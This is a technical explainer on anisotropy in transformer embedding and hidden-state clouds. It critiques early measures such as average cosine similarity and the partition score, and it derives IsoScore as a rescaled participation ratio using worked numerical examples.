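# Anisotropy of transformer embedding spaces and the IsoScore measure

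## What does it mean for embeddings to fill their space?

Transformers are the neural networks behind language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that often has thousands of entries in current models. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and the vectors for a large body of text form a cloud of points. This cloud often varies a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest, which is called anisotropy. Equal variation in every direction is called isotropy.

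### From token to prediction

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 36 layers, and vectors of 2,880 coordinates (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The number of coordinates is the ambient dimension, written n.

To process the token "bank" in "She paid the money into the bank", the model first looks it up in the embedding matrix, a learned table with one row of 2,880 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about money or a river.

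The vector then passes through the layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector. An attention module brings in information from the tokens that come earlier in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write out the resulting sum:

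hidden state after layer ℓ = embedding row + all attention and feed-forward updates from layers 1 to ℓ

A hidden state is the vector that the transformer computes for a token at a given layer. By the later layers, the hidden state for "bank" after "She paid the money into the" differs from the one after "She swam across the river to the". Each layer adds an update to the hidden state from the layer before. (This description leaves out normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies before each update.) If a layer adds the same vector to every token's hidden state, that vector stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it.

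After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state with each row of the unembedding matrix, a learned table with one row per token. A dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Each dot product is the score for one possible next token, and the model turns the 201,088 scores into probabilities.

Some models use one table for both embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. The smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the older literature, does this. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) retrains it with its original 12 layers, 768 coordinates and single table for 50,257 tokens. The gpt-oss models have two separate tables. One table of 201,088 by 2,880 holds about 0.58 billion numbers, and OpenAI counts 1.16 billion, twice as many, for embedding and unembedding together.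 The difference matters when measuring the tables. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that a tied table is more like the unembedding matrix of a comparable untied model than like that model's embedding matrix.

"The embeddings of a model" can refer to several different clouds of points, and a finding about one is not, by itself, evidence about another. The rows of the embedding matrix form one cloud, with one point per vocabulary entry, which researchers can study without running any text through the model. The hidden states at a chosen layer form another, with one point per token occurrence, so if "bank" appears 500 times in the text, it contributes 500 points. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) studied hidden states by running WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through four models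 and measuring each layer separately. Other researchers average the hidden states over each sentence and study the resulting cloud, which has one point per sentence.

### Mean, variance and the covariance spectrum

The four points (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4) in the plane have mean (5, 3), which is the average of each coordinate. The mean describes the location of the cloud of points. Subtracting it from each point leaves the displacements (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

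The variance of a coordinate is the average of its squared displacements, which is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 for both the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average of their products, (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. The covariance matrix has variances on the diagonal and covariances off it, so its rows here are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5).

The cloud is uneven, even though the variance is 2.5 along each coordinate axis. The coordinates have positive covariance, so the points tend to line up along the rising diagonal. The variance is 4 along the direction (1, 1) and only 1 along the perpendicular direction (1, −1).

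Those two directions are the cloud's principal components. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The variances along the components are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Listed from largest to smallest, λ1 to λn, they make up the covariance spectrum. In the example, the spectrum is 4 and 1. The total, 5, equals the sum of the two coordinate variances, and the first component accounts for 80% of it.

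Rotating the cloud changes the entries of its covariance matrix but not its spectrum. We look at the spectrum rather than the variances of the separate coordinates because the coordinate axes may not line up with the directions in which the cloud is long or short. The same method works for gpt-oss, where the covariance matrix has about 8.3 million entries and the spectrum has 2,880 values.

### Isotropy

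Rudman and colleagues call a distribution isotropic when its covariance matrix Σ is proportional to the identity matrix, meaning Σ = λI for some positive number λ. Equivalently, the eigenvalues of Σ are all equal.

Rudman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a line, a flat disk and a ball in three-dimensional space. With suitable scaling, their spectra are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) respectively. Only the ball is isotropic. The disk would be isotropic in two-dimensional space, but in three dimensions it leaves one direction empty. Isotropy is therefore always relative to the ambient dimension, and a cloud of points "fills" its space when it spreads evenly across all of that space's dimensions. IsoScore, the measure Rudman and colleagues propose, gives 0 for the line, 0.5 for the disk and 1 for the ball.

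Isotropy requires only that a cloud have equal variance in every direction, so clouds of very different sizes and shapes can be isotropic. Doubling every distance in a cloud multiplies all the eigenvalues by four, so equal eigenvalues stay equal. A solid cube is as isotropic as a ball, and so are four points at the corners of a square.

Clouds from real models fall somewhere between the line and the ball, in spaces with too many dimensions to draw. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers 18 models whose ambient dimensions range from 2,880 to 8,192.

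Isotropy entered the field as a theoretical assumption, before transformers existed. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) modelled static word vectors, which give each word one vector whatever its context. They assumed that these vectors have "no preferred direction in space" so that they could derive word co-occurrence statistics from the geometry. Vectors they trained on Wikipedia fitted the assumption fairly well. They tested whether a sum of exponentials barely changes with direction and whether the singular values are of comparable size, which is not quite the covariance definition of isotropy.

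### Off-centre clouds and uneven clouds

The covariance matrix depends only on displacements from the mean, so the location of the mean does not affect isotropy. Much of the literature nonetheless conflates the position of the cloud with its spread. Two toy clouds are enough to show the difference.

The points (11, 10), (9, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 9) form a cloud offset from the origin, with mean (10, 10). Its variance is 0.5 in every direction, so it is perfectly isotropic. But the vectors from the origin to the points all point in nearly the same direction. Their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) is above 0.99 for every pair. The literature usually describes such a common direction as a "narrow cone".

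The four vectors (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form a cloud stretched along the first axis. Their mean is the origin, and each vector's opposite is also in the cloud, so the vectors have no common direction. But the variance is 50 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The first principal component therefore carries 99% of the total variance, and the cloud is strongly anisotropic.

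Centring, which means subtracting the mean from every vector, removes the common direction from the offset cloud. It doesn't change the stretched cloud, whose mean is already zero. The spectrum stays the same in both cases. This distinction matters for real models because their means can be far from zero. Rudman and colleagues found that the mean of GPT-2's hidden states on WikiText-2 has coordinates ranging from −32.36 to 198.19.

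People mix the two up for a mathematical reason. If a researcher averages the products of the raw coordinates without centring them first, the result is the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, where μ is the mean vector. For the offset cloud, this uncentred matrix has eigenvalues 200.5 and 0.5, so a perfectly even cloud appears to have 401 times as much variance in the direction of the mean as in the perpendicular direction.

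Current papers still differ in what they call anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as vectors concentrating in a narrow cone with high cosine similarity, which means they share a common direction. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) uses the word for the length of the mean row of the embedding matrix. That length is 21.99 for gpt-oss-120b and 2.18 for the much smaller SmolLM2-135M. The average cosine between rows ranks the two models the other way, at 0.05 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.45 for SmolLM2-135M. The length of the mean is hard to interpret without the length of the rows themselves. A mean of length 22 is a slight offset if typical rows have length 100, but a large one if they have length 25. Neither the mean's length nor the average cosine measures how evenly the variance is spread.

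*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) defines anisotropy by both properties together, as a narrow cone with variance concentrated in a few dimensions, but its measurements are good evidence for keeping them separate. The average cosine between randomly paired hidden states is 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B, an older and mostly English model from Meta, and Qwen3-8B, a newer multilingual one from Alibaba. Yet at the layers compared, it takes 3,477 principal components to account for 98% of the variance in OPT-6.7B and only 2 in Qwen3-8B. OPT-6.7B is therefore close to the offset cloud, while Qwen3-8B is both offset and stretched. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of each property, which seems right. The word "anisotropy" is best kept for uneven variance, with "common direction"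 for the offset.

### Why anyone cares

The most practical worry concerns similarity scores. Search systems commonly turn a query and documents into vectors and rank the documents by cosine similarity to the query. In the offset cloud, every pair scores above 0.99, so a score of 0.99 doesn't show that two items are related. Uneven variance distorts the scores differently. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. If that coordinate separated praise from complaint, the score would barely reflect the difference.

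Directions with little variance can still carry information that matters for interpretability. Many interpretability researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the current popularity of the phrase to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request. Holmström and colleagues tested a method that keeps only the principal components that cover 98% of the variance. In several models, at the layers where the method gave the highest estimates of sharing between languages, those components held no usable information about which language a text was in. A simple classifier could recover the language from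 the discarded directions with 96–99% accuracy.

If the hidden states vary along only a handful of directions, some of the model's parameters may also be wasted, since every coordinate adds more of them. In gpt-oss-120b, one extra coordinate adds 402,176 parameters to the two token tables alone. Jha and Reagen (2025) raise this question about the vectors inside feed-forward networks in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*. They found that variance collapses into a narrow subspace as these networks get wider, and they describe much of the remaining space as under-utilised.

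A direction with little variance can still carry information that the model needs, as the language example shows, so it is doubtful that low variance implies low use. A later layer can also make up for small variance with large weights. For example, multiplying the second coordinate of the stretched cloud by 10 makes the cloud isotropic without changing what can be read from it. The most anisotropic models don't seem handicapped either. In the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families were the most extreme on both measures and also the best at carrying a skill learned in English over to other languages.

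## What do cosine similarity and the other early measures capture?

The usual citation for the "narrow cone" is Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019). The paper is mainly about how much a word's vector changes with its context, and its evidence for the cone is a baseline computed for that question. Suppose the vectors for "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Context barely affects "dog" if random words average 0, but if random words average 0.99, the vectors for "dog" are less similar to each other than those of random words are. Ethayarajh therefore measured the average cosine similarity between random words in every layer and subtracted it from the same-word average.

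### The 2019 measurement

Ethayarajh studied ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. ELMo is a 2018 model with two layers of recurrent networks. BERT is Google's 2018 transformer, and Ethayarajh used its base, cased version, which has 12 layers, along with the 12-layer GPT-2. Ethayarajh counted each model's input layer as layer 0. The text came from the 2012–2016 SemEval tasks on sentence similarity, in which the same words recur in many sentences, and Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five distinct contexts. The baseline for each layer used 1,000 word occurrences sampled at random.

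In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8. It then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also generally had higher values in their upper layers, though BERT's penultimate layer had a much higher value than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a vector from a word's spelling and ignores context, had a value near zero.

Ethayarajh argued that vectors pointing uniformly in all directions would have an average cosine similarity of 0, so the embeddings, whose average was higher, must occupy a narrow cone. An average well above 0 does rule out uniform directions, but vectors can also average 0 without being uniform.

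### What the average cosine measures

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product after scaling each to length 1. Call the scaled vectors u and v, and let m be the mean of all the scaled vectors in the cloud. If u and v are independent random draws, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

average of u · v = m · m = |m|²

The average random cosine is therefore the squared length of one mean vector, m. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports the average random cosine for three models of computer code, along with the length of the vectors' mean divided by their average length. This ratio is close to |m| when the vectors have similar lengths. The lowest values of the two measures in any layer are 0.74 and 0.85 for CodeLlama, 0.84 and 0.92 for Qwen2.5-Coder, and 0.94 and 0.97 for StarEncoder.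 Squaring the second number in each pair gives 0.72, 0.85 and 0.94, close to the first. The two measures are nearly the same measurement, although Diera and colleagues call them complementary.

The identity also gives the width of the cone, because the average cosine between the vectors and the direction of m is |m|. For the middle layers of GPT-2, |m| is √0.6, or about 0.77, which corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees from the axis, so the cone is not especially narrow. An average random cosine of 0.99 corresponds to about 6 degrees.

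Since the scaled vectors have length 1, their total variance is 1 − |m|². An average cosine of 0.6 therefore leaves a total variance of 0.4. That 0.4 could be spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 dimensions or lie almost entirely in one, and the average cosine would be the same.

The average cosine similarity can be close to 1 even for a perfectly isotropic cloud, if the cloud is far from the origin like the offset cloud in the previous section. Rudman and colleagues tested a Gaussian cloud in 10 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction and a mean of 20 in every coordinate. The squared length of the mean is 4,000, and the variance adds only 10 to the average squared length of a vector, so the average cosine is about 4,000/4,010, or 0.998.

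The second is a line through the origin, with equal numbers of points on each side. Half of random pairs point the same way and have cosine 1, and half point in opposite directions and have cosine −1, so the average is 0. This is the same average as for a ball centred on the origin, although all the line's variance lies in a single direction. Averaging the squared cosines would distinguish the two, giving 1 for the line and 1/n for the ball.

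Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) write in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* that the average cosine is 0 for any cloud whose mean is zero, whatever its shape. That is slightly too strong, because the average cosine depends on m, the mean of the scaled vectors, which can be nonzero even when the cloud's mean is zero. For example, if a quarter of the points on a line are at 3 and the rest are at −1, the mean is 0 but the average cosine is 0.25. For roughly symmetric clouds, centring brings the average cosine close to 0.

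Rudman and colleagues sampled 250,000 pairs from each model and found much lower average cosines than earlier work had. They attributed the difference to sampling noise in studies that used as few as 1,000 pairs, and concluded that the sample should be orders of magnitude larger than the embedding dimension. I don't think noise can explain a large gap.

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 0.032 in any number of dimensions. Differences in the text or in the choice of tokens are more likely causes than sampling error.

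### The partition score

The second early measure grew out of the theory of static word vectors, in which Arora and colleagues needed a certain sum of exponentials to be nearly the same in every direction. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, turned that requirement into a score. For a direction c of length 1 and a cloud of vectors v, they define

Z(c) = sum over all v of exp(c · v)

partition score = smallest Z(c) / largest Z(c)

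A score of 1 means that Z is the same in every direction.

For a Gaussian cloud of N points with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, Z(c) is approximately N exp(c · μ + ½ cᵀΣc). The first term in the exponent depends on the mean and the second on the variance in direction c. If the variance is equal in all directions, the second term cancels from the ratio, and the score is exp(−2|μ|). An isotropic cloud whose mean has length 3 therefore scores 0.0025.

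If the mean is zero, the score is exp(−(λ1 − λn)/2), so it responds to uneven variance. But it depends on the difference between the largest and smallest variances, which changes with the units. A centred cloud with variances 4 and 1 scores 0.22. Doubling every vector lowers the score to 0.0025, and dividing every vector by 10 raises it to 0.985, though neither changes the cloud's shape.

No formula gives the smallest and largest Z for a general cloud, and there are infinitely many directions to try. Mu and Viswanath therefore compute Z only at the eigenvectors of VᵀV, where V is the matrix with one word vector per row. They expand Z as a series. The first term that varies with direction comes from the mean, and the next, ½ cᵀVᵀVc, reaches its maximum and minimum at eigenvectors of VᵀV.

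The approximation is still affected by the mean. VᵀV is N times the uncentred matrix from the previous section, so for a cloud far from the origin, the leading eigenvector points roughly along the mean. A list of eigenvectors includes only one of the two opposite directions c and −c, so for the offset ball the approximation gives exp(−|μ|) instead of exp(−2|μ|). When the mean has length 3, this is 0.05 instead of 0.0025.

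Mu and Viswanath used the score to evaluate a treatment that subtracts the mean and then deletes the top two or three principal components. In two widely used sets of static vectors, the score rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. Because the treatment changes both the mean and the spread, these scores can't show how much each step contributed.

Rudman and colleagues also object that the approximate score changes when the cloud is rotated, but the change they report is probably due to a coding error. For a centred two-dimensional Gaussian with variances 1.8 and 0.2 along its principal components, they report 0.445 before rotation and about 0.67 after it. The eigenvectors rotate with the cloud, so the score should stay at exp(−0.8), or about 0.45. The higher figure matches exp(−0.4), which a program would return if it read the eigenvectors from the rows of a matrix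 that stores them in columns. The score does, however, depend on the mean and on the units.

### Variance explained

The variance explained by the first k principal components is their share of the total:

(λ1 + … + λk) / (λ1 + … + λn)

This measure uses the covariance spectrum directly. Moving, rotating or uniformly rescaling the cloud does not change the measure's value. Ethayarajh also used the measure, with k = 1, as a second baseline.

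Its weakness is the choice of k. If the first component has half the variance, the share for k = 1 is 50% whether the other half lies in one more direction or is spread over hundreds. The number of components needed to reach a chosen share likewise depends on the share chosen. If one direction out of 768 has 97% of the variance and the rest split the remaining 3% equally, one component is enough to reach 95%, but reaching 98% takes 257.

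The share of variance that the top components explain also depends on the ambient dimension. Ten components explain half the variance of an isotropic cloud in 20 dimensions but only 1.3% in 768. Plotting the whole spectrum avoids these problems but gives no single number to compare. Effective rank and IsoScore each summarize the whole spectrum in one number without a cut-off.

### Intrinsic dimension

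Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally, even if the cloud is curved. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral occupies three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on the sheet, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Principal component analysis doesn't reveal this lower dimension, because the rolled sheet varies in all three directions.

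Estimators use the distances between neighbouring points. On an m-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a small distance r grows in proportion to r to the power m. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, treat nearby points as scattered at random with constant density and choose the m that makes the observed distances most likely. For a point whose k nearest neighbours lie at distances T1 to Tk, from nearest to farthest, the estimate is

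m = (k − 1) / [log(Tk/T1) + … + log(Tk/Tk−1)]

The researcher chooses k and averages the estimates over all the points.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It estimates the intrinsic dimension, m, using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the density is constant over that short range, the probability that the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds t is t to the power −m, whatever the density is. The median ratio is therefore 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.007 in 100 dimensions. TwoNN finds the m that best fits the observed ratios. On 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet, Facco and colleagues obtained 2.01.

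Both methods use only close neighbours, so they don't measure how evenly a cloud varies overall. Rudman and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to two-dimensional Gaussian clouds whose variance along one axis was 1, 3 or 75 times the variance along the other. It gave 2.0 each time, because a small patch of any of these clouds looks like a patch of plane. A circle has equal variance in both directions of the plane, so it is isotropic, but its intrinsic dimension is 1. Some researchers have measured isotropy by dividing intrinsic dimension by ambient dimension. This would give 1 for the stretched Gaussian and 0.5 for the circle, even though the circle is more isotropic.

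The estimates can also be far from the true dimension, in either direction:

- **Too low:** *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested both estimators on 5,000 points from solid balls of known dimension. Both gave values that were too low, and the error grew with the true dimension.
- **Too high:** *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres, with slight noise in 32 dimensions. It overestimated the dimension by a factor of 2 to 18, and gave 18.7 for a true dimension of 1.

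Noise inflates an estimate of intrinsic dimension when the noise is larger than the gaps between neighbouring points, because the distances between them then reflect the noise instead of the surface. More data can make this worse by shrinking the gaps. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. With that precaution, the estimate can reveal a curved, low-dimensional surface that the covariance spectrum does not show.

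### One label for several quantities

Researchers still report the early measures as isotropy scores. *SemPA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Meta's LLaMA models to produce better sentence vectors and uses the partition score as its "isotropy score". The score rises from 0.417 with the prompting method *SemPA* builds on to 0.488 in LLaMA2-7B, and from 0.445 to 0.531 in LLaMA3-8B.

A weaker common direction could account for nearly all of that rise. Chen and colleagues also report a score based on the distances between random pairs of unit-length vectors. The rough average cosine implied by that score falls from 0.75 to 0.52 in LLaMA2-7B and from 0.67 to 0.42 in LLaMA3-8B. If the partition score also used unit-length vectors, the eigenvector approximation would give about exp(−|m|) from the common direction alone. This value rises from 0.42 to 0.49 for LLaMA2-7B and from 0.44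 to 0.52 for LLaMA3-8B, very close to the reported partition scores.

Even two partition scores may not be comparable. *CASE* (2025), a paper on sentence embeddings, replaces the eigenvectors with random directions. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the mean, so this version can miss a common direction that the eigenvector version would detect.

The clearest evidence that models can become much more isotropic by cosine without becoming more isotropic by the covariance definition comes from Meyer and Buys (2026). *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* reports both average cosine and IsoScore for nine language models trained further on ten African languages. Some runs added a penalty on the average cosine between tokens. By the identity above, this penalty is |m|² minus a constant, so it pushes the common direction towards zero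 but doesn't act directly on the spread of variance. In the final layer of Qwen3-8B, the average cosine fell by 0.69 while IsoScore was unchanged to three decimal places. Across all nine models, IsoScore stayed the same or fell by at most 0.011. Larger changes were possible, since a penalty aimed at IsoScore itself raised it by up to 0.029.

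## How does IsoScore work?

IsoScore turns the variances of a set of embeddings along its principal components into one number, which is 0 when all the variance lies along one line and 1 when it is equal in every direction. Rudman and colleagues define the score by an algorithm with several rescaling steps, which simplify to a short formula that uses the sum of the variances and the sum of their squares.

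### The algorithm

The earlier cloud of four points, (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4), is small enough to follow through every step.

The algorithm first rotates the cloud so that the principal components become the coordinate axes. It keeps all n components, so the rotation loses no information. Measured from the mean, the four points move to (2.83, 0), (−2.83, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). The coordinates now have zero covariance, and their variances are 4 and 1. The later steps use only these variances. Without the rotation, they would use the variances of the original coordinates, which are both 2.5, and this stretched cloud would get a perfect score.

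The variances form a vector, (λ1, …, λn), which the algorithm rescales to length √n:

scaled variance vector = √n (λ1, …, λn) / √(λ1² + … + λn²)

Dividing the variance vector by its length cancels any factor that all the variances share, which removes the units. Multiplying by √n then gives it the same length as the all-ones vector (1, …, 1), the diagonal of the identity matrix. An isotropic cloud of any size therefore gives exactly the all-ones vector. The four points give (1.37, 0.34).

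Next comes the distance from the scaled variance vector to the all-ones vector, which is 0.755 for the four points. Dividing by the largest possible distance gives what Rudman and colleagues call the isotropy defect:

δ = distance / √(2(n − √n))

Variances are never negative, so the scaled variance vector cannot point in the opposite direction from the all-ones vector, and the distance between them cannot reach 2√n, the maximum for two vectors of length √n. The distance is largest when the points lie on a line, which gives the variance vector (√n, 0, …, 0). The squared distance is then (√n − 1)² + (n − 1), which equals 2(n − √n). The defect is the distance divided by this largest distance, √(2(n − √n)), so it runs from 0 for a ball to 1 for a line. For the four points, it is 0.755/1.082, or 0.70.

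It would be simpler to stop here and report 1 − δ, but this number is a poor guide to how much of the space a cloud fills. For a cloud with equal variance in k directions and none in the others, the defect is

δ = √(n − √(nk)) / √(n − √n)

If n is very large and the cloud fills 1% of the dimensions, 1 − δ is about 0.05, five times too high. Rudman and colleagues therefore solve the equation for k:

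k = (n − δ²(n − √n))² / n

IsoScore applies this formula to every cloud, whether or not its variances are equal. In nine dimensions, a defect with δ² = 0.5 gives k = (9 − 3)²/9 = 4. The four points in the plane have k = 1.47.

Even a line occupies one dimension, so k runs from 1 to n. The last step stretches that range to run from 0 to 1 by taking (k − 1)/(n − 1), which gives the four points an IsoScore of 0.47. Written out in full:

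IsoScore = [(n − δ²(n − √n))² − n] / [n(n − 1)]

### A rescaled participation ratio

Most of the formula cancels. Let S be the sum of the variances, λ1 + … + λn, and let Q be the square root of the sum of their squares, √(λ1² + … + λn²).

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. Both vectors here have squared length n. The dot product of any vector with the all-ones vector is the sum of its entries, which for the scaled variance vector is √n S/Q. So:

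squared distance = 2n − 2√n S/Q

Dividing by 2(n − √n) gives δ². Multiplying δ² by n − √n therefore leaves half the squared distance:

δ²(n − √n) = n − √n S/Q

n − δ²(n − √n) = √n S/Q

Squaring the last line and dividing by n gives k:

k = S²/Q² = (λ1 + … + λn)² / (λ1² + … + λn²)

This is the participation ratio, or PR, and the final step turns it into

IsoScore = (PR − 1)/(n − 1)

The constant √(2(n − √n)) cancels out of the score because the algorithm divides by it to get the defect and multiplies it back in when converting the defect to k.

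The participation ratio (PR) is much older than IsoScore. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how similar the outputs of language models are, traces it to a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean. Each principal component has a share of the variance, pi = λi/S, and PR is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. That sum is the chance that two units of variance picked at random lie along the same component. If ten components share the variance equally, the chance is one in ten and PR is 10.

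A few cases confirm the algebra:

- Variances of 3 and 1 give PR = 16/10 = 1.6 and an IsoScore of 0.6. Rudman and colleagues obtained k = 1.6105 from sampled points. For variances of 75 and 1 they obtained 1.0281, and the exact value is 1.0267.
- Variances of 1.8 and 0.2 give PR = 4/3.28 = 1.22 and an IsoScore of 0.22. These are the variances in the paper's rotation test, where the sampled score was 0.216. The gap is two or three times the typical sampling error for 100,000 points, the stated sample size, but still tiny.
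- Rudman and Eickhoff describe a cloud in 768 dimensions with variances 10, 6, 4 and 4 and 764 variances of 1. The sum is 788 and the sum of squares is 932, so PR is 666 and the IsoScore is 0.867. They give 0.86.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports IsoScore and the participation ratio divided by n (PR/n) for 19 models that turn text into vectors. BERT-base has an IsoScore of 0.064 and a PR/n of 0.065, and the small sentence model all-MiniLM-L6 has 0.370 and 0.371. Computing IsoScore from PR/n reproduces the reported IsoScore to within about 0.001 for all 19 models. The derivation establishes the identity, and this agreement is only a mild test of it, because the two quantities differ by about 0.001 at these widths anyway.

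The formula also gives a shorter way to compute the score, without rotation or eigenvectors. The sum of the variances is the trace of the covariance matrix Σ (the sum of its diagonal entries), and the sum of squared variances is the trace of Σ². Because Σ is symmetric, the trace of Σ² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of Σ. The covariance matrix of the four points has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Its trace is 5 and its squared entries add up to 17, so PR = 25/17 ≈ 1.47, as before.

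The calculation needs a centred covariance matrix. The earlier offset cloud has an IsoScore of 1, but its uncentred matrix gives a score of 0.005. A researcher who forgets to subtract the mean would mistake a shared direction for extreme anisotropy.

### The same measure as an angle, and in brain imaging

Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, interpret the isotropy defect geometrically. The scaled variance vector and the all-ones vector both lie on a sphere of radius √n, so the straight-line distance between them depends only on the angle α between them. Here cos α = S/(√n Q), and squaring it gives PR/n. For variances of 3 and 1, α is 26.6 degrees and cos² α is 0.8, so PR is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Unlike the average cosine similarity, cos α does not depend on the cloud's mean.

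Medical imaging has used an equivalent measure since the 1990s. Fractional anisotropy, or FA, describes how strongly water in a small region of the brain diffuses along one direction rather than equally in all of them. Its input is a 3-by-3 diffusion tensor, whose three eigenvalues play the role of the variances. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2023), in *Metrics for quantifying isotropy in high dimensional unsupervised clustering tasks*, give the formula, with λ̄ as the mean eigenvalue:

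FA² = (3/2) × [(λ1 − λ̄)² + (λ2 − λ̄)² + (λ3 − λ̄)²] / (λ1² + λ2² + λ3²)

The sum in square brackets equals Q² − S²/3, so FA² = (3/2)(1 − PR/3) = (3 − PR)/2. Therefore 1 − FA² = (PR − 1)/2, which is IsoScore in three dimensions. A tensor with eigenvalues 10, 2 and 2 has an FA of 0.77 and an IsoScore of 0.41. Replacing the factor 3/2 with n/(n − 1) makes 1 − FA² equal to IsoScore in n dimensions.

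Rudman and colleagues call IsoScore the first score to build the mathematical definition of isotropy into its formula. That may be true among measures used for language embeddings, but not in general. They contributed a way to compare embedding clouds on a common scale and tests that exposed faults in the measures then in use.

### What "dimensions used" means

If a cloud has equal variance in k of its n dimensions and none in the others, its participation ratio is exactly k and its IsoScore is

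(k − 1)/(n − 1)

In nine dimensions, the score therefore rises in steps of 0.125 as k goes from 1 to 9. The score is always within 1/n of k/n, so the two are close when n is large. Rudman and colleagues conclude that IsoScore is approximately the fraction of dimensions that a point cloud uses uniformly.

*Isotropy and Geometry of Pretrained Protein LMs* (2025) applies this reading to models trained on protein sequences. It multiplies each IsoScore by n − 1 and adds 1 to get the number of "effectively used" dimensions, so ProteinBERT's score of 0.23 becomes 120 dimensions. By the identity, this number is the participation ratio.

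When the variances are unequal, the score doesn't measure how many dimensions a cloud literally "used". Rudman and colleagues match every cloud to the evenly spread cloud that has the same isotropy defect, and they call the result a heuristic. But very different clouds can have the same match. Suppose a cloud varies in all 768 dimensions, with half its variance in one direction and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 767. Its participation ratio is 3.99, almost the same as that of a cloud with equal variance in four directions and none in the other 764.

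The participation ratio (PR) gives a reliable lower limit on the number of directions with variance. Rudman and colleagues prove that a cloud with variance in only k directions has an IsoScore of at most (k − 1)/(n − 1), and that it reaches this maximum only when the k variances are equal. A PR of 120 therefore guarantees that at least 120 directions have some variance. The number may be higher, and even directions with small variances can carry information. Holmström and colleagues recovered a text's language from directions that held only 2% of the variance.

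The count k also cannot fall below 1, because the heuristic's formula gives k = 1 when IsoScore is 0 and a larger k for every other score. The formula therefore does not support Rudman and colleagues' statement that GPT and GPT-2 embeddings do not use even a single dimension isotropically, in the sense of the heuristic. A supportable statement is that these embeddings have a participation ratio close to 1.

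Because IsoScore is a fraction, the same number of effective dimensions (PR) gives a lower score in a wider space. A PR of 40 corresponds to an IsoScore of 0.051 in 768 dimensions and 0.0095 in 4,096. It is better to report both PR and IsoScore when comparing models of different widths.

Effective rank gives another count of dimensions. It is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's normalised singular values, which for a covariance matrix are the variance shares pi:

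effective rank = exp(−p1 log p1 − … − pn log pn)

*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares the participation ratio with effective rank. Both equal K when K variances are equal and the rest are zero. Otherwise effective rank is never the smaller of the two, because entropy gives more weight to the many small variances. The cloud with half its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over 767 has a participation ratio of 4 and an effective rank of 55. Neither number is clearly the true count of dimensions in use. The participation ratio mostly measures how far the largest variances dominate.

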